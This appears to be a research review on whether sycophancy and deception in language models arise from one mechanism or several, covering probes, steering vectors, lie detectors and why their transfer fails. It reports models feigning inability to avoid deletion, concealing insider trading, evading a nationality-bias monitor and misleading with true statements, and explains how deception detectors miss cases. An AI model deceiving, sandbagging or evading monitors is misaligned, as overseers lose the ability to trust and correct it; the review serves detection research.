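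For each type of claim and each model, Baez and colleagues collected 500 sycophantic replies and 500 non-sycophantic ones. They trained probes to tell the two groups apart and computed steering vectors from the difference between the groups' average activations. The table shows how well each probe and vector worked on its own type of sycophancy and on the other. Probe scores are AUROCs, and steering scores are how far the vector could move the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points.

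| Model and behavior tested | Probe for the same type | Probe for the other type | Vector for the same type | Vector for the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two types seem to share most of their representation. The steering vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.84, and each vector worked about equally well on both types. Each probe's score fell by only 0.06 or 0.07 when tested on the other type. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and the probes' scores fell by 0.22 and 0.30.

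The Llama result still falls short of a double dissociation because only the opinion vector was selective. It moved sycophancy about opinions by 59 points and sycophancy about facts by 11, whereas the factual vector moved sycophancy about facts by 22 points and sycophancy about opinions by 19. The factual vector may simply be weak, and Baez and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features of the factual examples affected it.

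In Llama, a probe trained on both types together scored 0.92 on each, which is also hard to reconcile with full separation. If the two signals lay on perpendicular axes with equal and independent noise, the best single direction for both would run midway between them and score only about 0.84. The higher score suggests that Llama has some shared signal that the separate probes missed, although the real noise may not be equal and independent.

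The wording of the replies may explain part of the difference between the models. A classifier given only the text reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 for Gemma, almost as high as the probes, but 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma often gives way with stock phrases such as "You're absolutely right", and a probe that detected those phrases would transfer well whatever mechanism produced them. Testing whether the text classifier also transfers between facts and opinions would help show how much of the probes' success depends on wording. Steering is better evidence of a single mechanism in Gemma, but the vectors might act on the production of an apology, a last step that separate mechanisms could share.

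### Why separable does not mean separate

Baez and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. The probes scored 1.00 in both models, including Gemma, where one steering vector could substitute for the other. The two types of conversation differ in content, so the model's activity must differ too. A probe could similarly distinguish sums about apples from sums about oranges even if the model had only one way to add. Perfect separation shows that the model's activity contains information about the type of conversation, but it is only weak evidence that the model handles the two types through different mechanisms.

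Nearly perpendicular directions don't prove that two behaviors have separate mechanisms either, because the same components can write in both directions. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between paired prompts. In five models, the top heads for agreement with opinions overlapped far more than chance with those for agreement with false claims, but the directions for the two behaviors had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. Pandey points out that sharing components and sharing directions are logically independent. But the overlap doesn't prove a shared mechanism, and switching off the shared heads had only small, inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions.

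### What follows for steering

If the results for Gemma and Llama hold up, the number of mechanisms behind sycophancy may differ between models. A detector trained on factual cases would then catch most opinion cases in one model and miss many in another, so developers would have to repeat the transfer test for each model. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each model wrote its own replies and the researchers steered Gemma at layer 18 and Llama at layer 10.

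Baez and colleagues used the difference to reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one vector computed from both types of example, they lowered the rate to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions at best. When they applied the two vectors separately and adjusted the strength of each, they reached 9% and 7%. In both cases they excluded settings that made more than 10% of replies unclassifiable, which they took as a sign of damage to the model.

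Adjusting the strengths of two vectors gives more settings to choose from than adjusting one. If the combined vector is roughly an average of the other two, the two-vector search includes nearly everything the one-vector search could find, so it should do at least as well in any model. The 7-point gain on opinions is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that Llama has two mechanisms. There is no such comparison for Gemma, where two nearly parallel vectors should offer little advantage.

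### Three modes set by three prompts

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) distinguishes kinds of sycophancy by their apparent motive. Three system prompts told Gemma-2-9B to play someone who agrees to preserve warmth and harmony, someone who flatters to gain approval, or someone who gives in to avoid conflict. A fourth described a balanced, honest person. The model received each of 948 situations under all four prompts. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken worries about her treatment.

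The replies were hard to tell apart. Another language model read them and tried to identify the prompt, with a fifth, anti-sycophantic prompt added to the options. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a probe inside the model separated the conditions perfectly from layer 14 on. Jain and colleagues see this as a hidden difference between modes that produce similar behavior.

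The comparison between the judge and the probe is unfair. The judge saw only the reply, while the probe used the model's activity at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the description of the person. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting which description the model had just read. Before some analyses, the researchers also subtracted the activity for the neutral prompt on the same situation. This removes the effect of the situation and leaves the effect of the system prompt, which the researchers had varied deliberately.

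Jain and colleagues addressed this objection with 80 new scenarios that had no description of a person. A probe trained on these separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, so the system prompts can't be the only reason the modes could be separated. But each mode had its own type of scenario. In the first, someone vulnerable sought reassurance; in the second, agreeing was a way to gain status; and in the third, someone hostile threatened confrontation. A probe that detected vulnerability, reward and threat in the text would score just as well, even if the model agreed through the same mechanism each time. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the situation text.

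In a stricter test, the researchers trained a probe on scenarios with the system prompts and tested it on scenarios without them. At layer 18 it was 35% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. This failure is hard to interpret because a system prompt shifts all of the model's activations, which can put a good probe's threshold in the wrong place. After the researchers standardized each set of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, the best of six layers. The directions from the two sets were only weakly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.12.

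Something therefore carries over from the prompts to the scenarios, but it may be the subject matter rather than the motive. The prompt for the conflict-avoiding person and its matching scenarios all mention backlash and confrontation. To separate motive from subject, one could give the model the same situation each time, vary only what it stands to gain or lose, and check whether interventions specific to one mode change its replies.

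### Adding a mode and removing it

Jain and colleagues intervened on the modes in two ways. They added a mode's average difference from the neutral condition, along the eight main directions of that difference, while the model processed a neutral prompt. They also removed a mode's main directions while the model played the corresponding person. The table shows how much of the behavioral shift the addition reproduced at layer 18, with its standard deviation, and how much removing 32 directions disrupted the output at layer 22. The last column gives the number of attention heads, out of 96, whose removal disrupted that mode much more than the others.

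| Mode | Shift reproduced by adding | Disruption from removing | Selective heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping harmony | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 6.3% | 26 |
| Seeking approval | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 1.2% | 0 |

Adding the directions reproduced most of the shift in two of the three modes, although only the figure for approval-seeking is precise. Removing them changed little, which can happen when a model has other ways to produce the same behavior. The researchers removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later attention heads may have copied the same information again from the description of the person in the prompt. The modes also share a dominant direction, so adding any one mode's direction partly adds general sycophancy.

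The low figures are also partly due to how disruption is measured. A score of 100% would mean that removing the directions did as much damage as setting the layer's entire output to zero, which also destroys information about grammar and the situation. The directions could therefore carry all the information specific to a mode and still score only a few percent.

The paper is inconsistent about attention heads. Its abstract says the modes "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but the body reports that they use a largely shared set of heads. Only the harmony mode had selective heads, and even these may just reflect that the mode is easier to disrupt in general, which would be at best a single dissociation. The paper lists detailed results for six heads in layer 22, and removing any of them disrupted the harmony mode most, even for two heads that the paper describes as a hub for all three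 modes.

Jain and colleagues also removed heads in pairs. When the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, they called the heads backups for each other. The A/B table suggests the opposite, since removing both parts did more harm there than the separate removals combined. A joint effect below the sum is more typical of parts that work in a chain.

### A stated opinion and bare doubt

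The best evidence for several mechanisms concerns a single outcome, a model abandoning a correct answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Sixing Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)." They replaced each attention head's output, one head at a time, with its output when the user had stated no opinion, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

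Attention heads after layer 16 retrieve an answer whether or not the user states an opinion. Some earlier heads carry the opinion to the end of the prompt, where it influences what the later heads retrieve. In a sample selected to include only sycophantic cases, replacing the output of the four most important early heads cut the rate of sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%.

Mostly the same early heads carried the user's opinion when its form changed. Eight of the top ten heads recurred when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected after the model first answered correctly, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". These heads therefore seem to track which answer the user prefers rather than a particular wording.

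The result changed when the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the top ten early heads were the same as when the user named an answer, and the correlation between the heads' effects was 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for the other variations. Several of the heads specific to doubt carried information about the model's original, correct answer. Sixing Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, so that the model gives a different one.

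This is closer to degeneracy than the earlier results. Promoting a wrong answer and suppressing the right one are different computations, and both lead the model to drop its correct answer. But the two mechanisms partly overlap. They share four of the 544 early heads, far more than the 0.2 we would expect by chance, and both probably rely on the same later heads to retrieve the new answer. The evidence for suppression is also indirect, because it comes from probes. Disabling the opinion heads and then expressing bare doubt would test whether suppression works without promotion.

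Models may differ here too. Gemma-2-9B gave up a correct answer in only 0.8% of cases when the user merely expressed doubt. That left 12 examples, too few to trace the attention heads involved.

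## Is deception one mechanism or several?

Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing a belief that one knows is false. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can know or intend anything, so some researchers instead say that a system deceives if it causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve its goals. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) discusses both definitions. Studies of deception in language models cover several behaviors, some of which require no intent to mislead.

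| Behavior | Example | Does it require intent to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | A model playing a publicist denies a man's conviction, which it reports correctly when asked neutrally | No, only a belief that the statement is false |
| Misleading with a true statement | A witness asked whether he ever had Swiss bank accounts replies that his company had one | Yes, otherwise it is just a poor answer |
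| Feigned inability | A model facing deletion if it plays chess too well picks a bad move | Yes, though a model may also deny an ability out of habit |
| Role-play | A model playing a press officer blames a drug recall on the packaging | No, since the user may know it is fiction |
| Unfaithful explanation | A model picks an answer because of a star printed beside it, then gives other reasons | No, since the model may not have access to the real reason |

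In the table, "lying" means saying something false while believing it to be false, which is how most lie-detection researchers use the word. The witness is from a US perjury case, Bronston v. United States. He had held personal Swiss accounts, but his true answer implied that he had not.

A model may reliably cause false beliefs without intending to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would act differently if she expected something else. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for behavior like the poker player's, and argue that it is the most important kind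 for a safety detector to catch.

A strategy can be hard to tell from a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which training rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities, and either mechanism would produce the same summaries.

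### Evidence for something shared

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on very simple material and found that it also worked in much more realistic scenarios. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A system prompt instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers supply the same reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and train the probe to identify which prompt the model received from the model's activity. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

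This probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test. The original work also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a replication that found a discrepancy in the code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The transfer result stands because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, but the probe is less useful for flagging deceptive replies than it first seemed.

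In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot whose boss asks whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may treat this as an instruction to play a dishonest character. The training prompts also ask the model to pretend, so the probe may work in both settings partly because it detects dishonest role-play rather than an intention to deceive.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception with deception that nobody asked for, in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a situation and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to leave things out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive.

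The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, found in the activity during the replies, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The similar figure for the refusal directions could have come from a shared set of comparison prompts, but here each kind of deception had its own honest replies for comparison. The deception directions therefore seem to share something, but it could be the conflict between the reply and the fact stated in the prompt, which occurs in both settings, rather than an intention to deceive.

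Probes carried over better in one direction than in the other:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Spontaneous deception | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These AUROCs measure how well the probes distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones. The gap was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed deception recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while a probe trained on spontaneous deception recognized at least 92% of each instructed type. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect more obvious ones. A probe trained on instructed deception may also rely on traces of the instruction that spontaneous deception lacks.

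Steering with the direction from one kind of deception also affected the other kind. When the model had an incentive to fabricate, another model scored its fabrication at 6 out of 100 on average. Adding the direction from instructed deception raised the score to 85, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. When the prompt ordered the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 93 to 7, and subtracting the spontaneous one lowered it to 38.

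The similarity of about 0.5 does not explain this success, because Luikham took the steering directions from the last token of the prompt. The instructed and spontaneous directions at that token were nearly perpendicular at layer 35, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Two such directions could produce the same effect by acting on one later mechanism or on two. But Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the directions may have been more alike.

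*Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transfer between languages and even between models. It describes a model's activity by its similarity to that model's activity on 48 neutral prompts, which makes different models comparable. A probe trained on these similarities in Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Another probe, trained only on English lies, ranked every lie above every truthful response in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. All the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and every lie was told on instruction. A probe that detected the instruction to lie, rather than the lie itself, might transfer just as well.

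### Evidence for variety

Other detectors have failed on types of deception that were missing from their training. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including factual lies, sycophancy, feigned inability and unfaithful explanation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On types of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. Training on a wider mix of lies did not help.

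Detectors trained on other types of lie found it nearly impossible to detect feigned inability. But a detector trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII text also detected deliberately bad chess moves. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that how well a detector transferred depended more on surface similarity than on the categories of lie they had defined.

Probes have had similar problems. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains honest and deceptive replies from six scenarios. *Did you lie?* reports that linear probes and another type of detector performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

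To find out what makes a probe succeed, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the other three factors together explained about 6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

These percentages do not show that different instructions activate different mechanisms for deceiving, because some instructions may just produce bad probes. A factor's share of the variance also depends on the options tested, and the researchers tried only three layers.

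A more direct test is whether a probe works best on the type of deception it was designed for. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best all-round alternative had 0.72. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. They also created a dataset for each type, and the matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16, where chance alone would produce about three such cases.

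The probes therefore have some specialization, but they probably do not detect 16 separate signals. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. The 16 probes formed four groups, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect fewer than 16 core directions.

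### True statements that mislead

Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. Berger disputes this because a model can deceive by saying something true. When given two examples and asked to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose a misleading but true answer to 74 of 97 questions, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 67. Mistral-7B did so no more often than chance.

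Berger also trained probes to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then tested them on the answers to the same 97 questions. In Llama, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading true answers and 23% of the honest answers. In Gemma, the figures were 84%, 47% and 18%. Missing about half of the misleading true answers is a serious problem for anyone who uses a truth probe to detect deception, but it is not evidence of a second mechanism, because a truth probe is only meant to flag false statements.

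When Berger trained the probes on statements that answered a question, they caught 74% of the misleading answers in Llama and 64% in Gemma, with fewer false alarms. The new probes may have learned to detect answers that do not fit the question. For example, one misleading answer to a question about a hippopotamus's diet was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

### A hundred directions

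Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found many directions related to deception in a single model's activity. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Then they removed the probe's direction from the activity, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. They report about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion.

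A single signal could produce counts this high. Suppose that right and wrong arguments differ along only one direction, but the probe has too little data to find it exactly and learns a direction at an angle θ to it. Removing the learned direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the difference. If every new probe is off by the same angle, the fraction left after *n* rounds is

(sin θ)ⁿ.

At 60°, it takes 20 rounds to reduce the difference to about 6% of its original size, and at 75° it takes 80. The number of rounds therefore depends on how accurate the probes are, as well as on how the model represents deception. Larger models also have more dimensions in which a probe can go wrong.

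Boxo and colleagues caution that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception. For example, their probes might respond to weak arguments whether or not the model was trying to mislead anyone.

### Other reasons why transfer fails

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for their result, none of which requires separate mechanisms for deception. The model may lack access to the cause of its answer, its apparent lies may be reflexes, or the context may have changed what it believes. In each case, a detector could still score well in training by learning the surface form of the examples.

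A detector for sycophantic lies might learn to recognize agreement, and one for feigned inability might learn to recognize denials. Neither would work on the other kind of lie, even if the model produced both in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on their examples with simple prompting and no fine-tuning. The transcripts therefore contain enough information for one general judgment about lying, which the fine-tuned detectors failed to learn.

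*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows that a learned direction can be fragile. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the copies' activations apart. In four of the models, the probes worked almost as well on a different set of questions. But when Zolfaghari paraphrased the original questions, the probes' AUROC fell to near chance. Fine-tuning also left a strong trace in the activations whether the answers were right or wrong, so a probe may partly detect how the model was trained.

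The labels may also be wrong. About 25% of them changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their examples, and for one type of sycophancy the figure was 46%. A simple calculation shows how much random errors could matter. If a fraction *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, a perfect detector ranks a pair correctly when both labels are right, is at chance when one is wrong, and ranks the pair the wrong way round when both are. Its measured AUROC is

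(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e.

If a quarter of the labels were wrong, this would be 0.75, close to the detectors' score on new types of lie. But random errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would also have limited the score on familiar types, which was 0.95, and because Hopkins and colleagues had revised the labels before the main experiments.

Systematic labeling errors could explain why a deception detector fails, because the detector can learn them. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user asks a question about viruses, demands a one-letter answer, and says that the correct one will help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A simple labeling rule would count this as deception, even though the response disclosed that the wrong answer was deliberate. If many examples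 of one type of deception are really open refusals, a detector trained on them may learn to recognize refusal and then fail on real lies.

Role-play makes it difficult to know what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach, it described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins between lines of dialogue, as if writing fiction. In such scenarios, it nearly always dropped the role when told it could stop. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think this prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini was making an honest mistake when it called itself Qwen, and a deception detector would be correct not to flag the claim.

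Finally, the model may not have access to the cause of its answer. One process may use the star to choose an answer while another writes an explanation from the content of the question. If the two do not exchange information, the model gives a wrong explanation without concealing anything. Hopkins and colleagues asked the same model that gave the answer whether it had lied, so they may have trained it to report something it could not detect. Models without fine-tuning did better when asked about a transcript in the third person than when asked about themselves, which supports this idea. This explanation matters less for probes, which do not rely on the model's self-reports, but a probe also fails if the relevant information is missing from the activity it reads.

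### Recovering a shared direction

The probe itself may be the problem, as with the earlier probe for false statements that relied mostly on length. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their probes for true and false statements transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They scored just as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. But a single probe trained on all the domains scored about as well on each as the best specialized probe.

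Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions exist side by side, and that failed transfer does not rule out a general one. They are right, but a successful joint probe doesn't prove that the domains share a signal either. Suppose seven domains have seven perpendicular signals, one per domain, and each signal separates true from false by six standard deviations. A direction midway between all seven would still separate true from false in each domain by 6/√7, or about 2.3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

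Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves to explain why their general direction did not improve the model's answers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the specific directions made the right answer to a factual question about 5% more likely relative to a wrong one, on average, while steering along the general direction made it about 7% less likely. These effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favors directions learned from factual statements, but the results do not support the idea that the model uses the general direction to produce true answers.

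They also found that a modified cosine similarity predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would work on another's data. For probe directions *w_A* and *w_B*, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activity in the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity was a much worse predictor, because it gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activity hardly varies. Two probe directions can therefore look nearly perpendicular and still classify most examples in the same way. But the modified measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. That it predicts transfer is unsurprising, and it says little about why the probes agree.

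In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restored transfer without training on the new type of deception. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on other scenarios. With the model's full activity as input, the probe scored 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on feigned inability. They then split the activity into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most in the training data, and searched the first 100 for a subset that transferred well. Probes limited to about 15 components scored 0.93 and 0.83 on the same tests, close to the scores of probes trained on the new scenarios.

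The search used labels from the new scenarios to choose the components, which weakens the result. Even if two types of deception had nothing in common, roughly half of the 100 components would shift in the same direction for both by chance. A search with access to the labels could keep those and drop the rest. Yoo and Skapars tested their choices on held-out examples, but a chance agreement between two scenarios would hold for those examples too.

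Their other method avoids this problem. They had a language model compare the training examples that activated each component most and least, and rate how likely the difference was to apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.88 on insider trading, up from 0.71, but only 0.66 on feigned inability, up from 0.61. So the original probe had missed a signal that role-play shares with lying about insider trading. The evidence for a signal shared with feigned inability is much weaker. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any of these components while the model was running, so it is unclear whether the model uses them to deceive.

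### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each explanation of failed transfer predicts a different result when the experiment changes.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Give both types of example the same topic, format and wording | Transfer improves |
| Wrong labels | Keep only cases where the deception depends on what the listener knows | Transfer improves |
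| Changed belief | Drop cases where the model also acts as if its false statement were true | Transfer improves |
| No access to the cause | Read the activity while the model chooses its answer, not while it explains it | Detection improves |
| Separate mechanisms | Make all these changes, then ablate the parts behind one type | Transfer still fails and the other type continues |

The insider trading scenario could be adapted for this purpose. In one version, the model could hide the tip from its boss only by falsely denying it, in another only by giving a true but misleading answer, and in a third only by claiming that it could not access its records. The hidden fact, the listener and the incentive would stay the same. In some runs, the boss would already have proof of the tip. A model that deceives strategically should then stop hiding it, while a model acting on reflex might continue.

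The researchers would next look for parts whose ablation makes the model's answers honest in the first version without removing the information about the tip, and then ablate those parts in the other two versions. If this makes the answers honest in all three, one mechanism probably triggers the concealment, even though the model conceals in different ways. If ablating one set of parts stops only the denials and ablating another stops only the misleading answers, the two probably depend on different mechanisms. Luikham's steering experiments are the closest to this test so far, but adding a direction can produce deception through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

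A double dissociation would not settle whether this is degeneracy, because a denial and a misleading true statement are different behaviors, even though both serve to leave the boss with the same false belief. To test for degeneracy, the researchers could let the model choose how to deceive the boss and disable the parts it needs for denials. If it then misled the boss with true statements, and became honest only when they also disabled the parts behind those statements, it would have two ways to achieve the same deception.

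## Can one labeled feature stand for a whole category of behavior?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when a model denies having had a stock tip, and labels it "deception". Someone who reads the label might expect the feature to be active during true but misleading answers too. The researcher could have meant any of four claims, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Does degeneracy threaten it? | Does reuse threaten it? |
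|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is active whenever the behavior occurs | Look for the behavior without the feature | Yes, because another mechanism may not involve the feature | No |
| The feature is active only when the behavior occurs | Look for the feature in other behaviors | No | Yes, because the feature may contribute to those too |
| The feature causes the behavior | Steer with the feature or ablate it | No, though a backup can hide the effect of an ablation | No, though steering may have side effects |
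| The feature is the only cause | Ablate the feature and check whether the behavior still occurs | Yes, because another mechanism may still produce it | No |

If a behavior requires a feature, the feature must be active whenever the behavior occurs. The converse does not hold. For example, a feature that represents the listener's mistaken belief might be active in every case of deception without influencing what the model says.

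Most labels rest on evidence for the second claim, because they summarize the texts on which a feature is most active. Labeling does not involve searching for deceptive texts on which the feature is inactive, so the first claim remains untested. Testing the other two requires interventions. The label's wording and categories also come from whoever writes it. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people can mistake such categories for the model's own.

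### When the mix of mechanisms changes

The first claim could go wrong if, for example, three mechanisms produced all of a model's deceptive replies, and a feature labeled "deception" was active in most cases of the first mechanism but few cases of the third.

| Mechanism | Cases the feature catches | Share of deception in testing | Share of deception in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 20% |
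| 2 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The fraction of deceptive replies that the feature catches, known as its recall, is

recall = Σ_i p_i r_i,

where *p_i* is the share of cases from mechanism *i* and *r_i* is the fraction of those that the feature catches. In testing this is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 75.5%. In use it is 36%, although the feature works exactly as before. Depending on the mix, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 95%. The three separate rates would therefore be more useful to a developer than the average, but to measure them the developer has to know which mechanism produced each reply.

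A developer can also change the mix by accident. Suppose the developer uses the feature to find deceptive replies and trains the model not to produce them, and this eliminates exactly the cases that the feature catches. Out of every 1,000 deceptive replies, 245 remain: 35 from the first mechanism, 120 from the second and 90 from the third. If the feature still catches the same fraction of each mechanism's cases, its recall on the remaining deception is only 37%.

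A feature that is also active outside the category causes false alarms. Suppose 1% of replies are deceptive, and the feature is also active in 5% of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies with the mix of mechanisms seen in testing, it would flag about 76 deceptive replies and 495 honest ones, so 13% of the flagged replies would be deceptive. With the mix seen in actual use, it would flag 36 deceptive replies and the same 495 honest ones, which lowers that share to 7%.

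### Can a category with several mechanisms be useful?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the debate to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they probably don't share a single physical state when they feel it. If so, pain is not identical to any one of those states. By the same reasoning, if a model's denials and misleading answers involve different features, deception is not identical to either feature.

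Deception could be defined as a list of features, such as "feature 12 or feature 907 or feature 3,310". Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that a list of alternatives like this is unlikely to be a category in any lower-level science or to appear in that science's laws. The list might still work as a detector, but it gives no reason to expect that the next kind of deception will involve a feature already on it.

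Fodor thought that sciences such as psychology could find generalizations that a description of physical parts would miss. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example in 1984. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. But a description of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles would not explain why people with different learning histories and movements all dial the same number.

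Putnam's animals are more like separately trained models than like one model with several mechanisms. A closer parallel is Terence Horgan's 1993 suggestion that different neural states might realize the same mental state even in one person at one moment.

Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental states might have different physical realizers but reached the opposite conclusion to Fodor's. He argued in 1992 that scientific categories group things by what they can cause, and that each instance of a mental state can cause only what its physical realizer can cause. Instances whose realizers can cause different things therefore do not form one scientific category. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Results from a study that samples only jadeite may not hold for nephrite. Similarly, results from a study of deception that uses only denials may not hold for misleading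 true statements. Kim's argument would lead us to expect the poor transfer of fine-tuned lie detectors, though it could have other causes.

A generalization can still hold across different mechanisms. Temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but has a different basis in a solid or a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists still use one concept because the laws of thermodynamics do not depend on those differences. Deception might be similar for some purposes. A rule such as "the model deceives more often when it has more to gain" could hold for all three mechanisms in the invented example, even though no single feature detects them all.

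William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that apparent cases of multiple realization often arise because philosophers classify mental states more coarsely than brain states. Philosophers count an octopus and a human as both being in pain, but treat any small difference between their brains as a different kind of brain state. Bechtel and Mundale argue that many of these apparent cases disappear when mental states and brain states are described at the same level of detail. They point to research on vision, where neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human brains by studying other species. That would be hard to explain if each species saw by different means.

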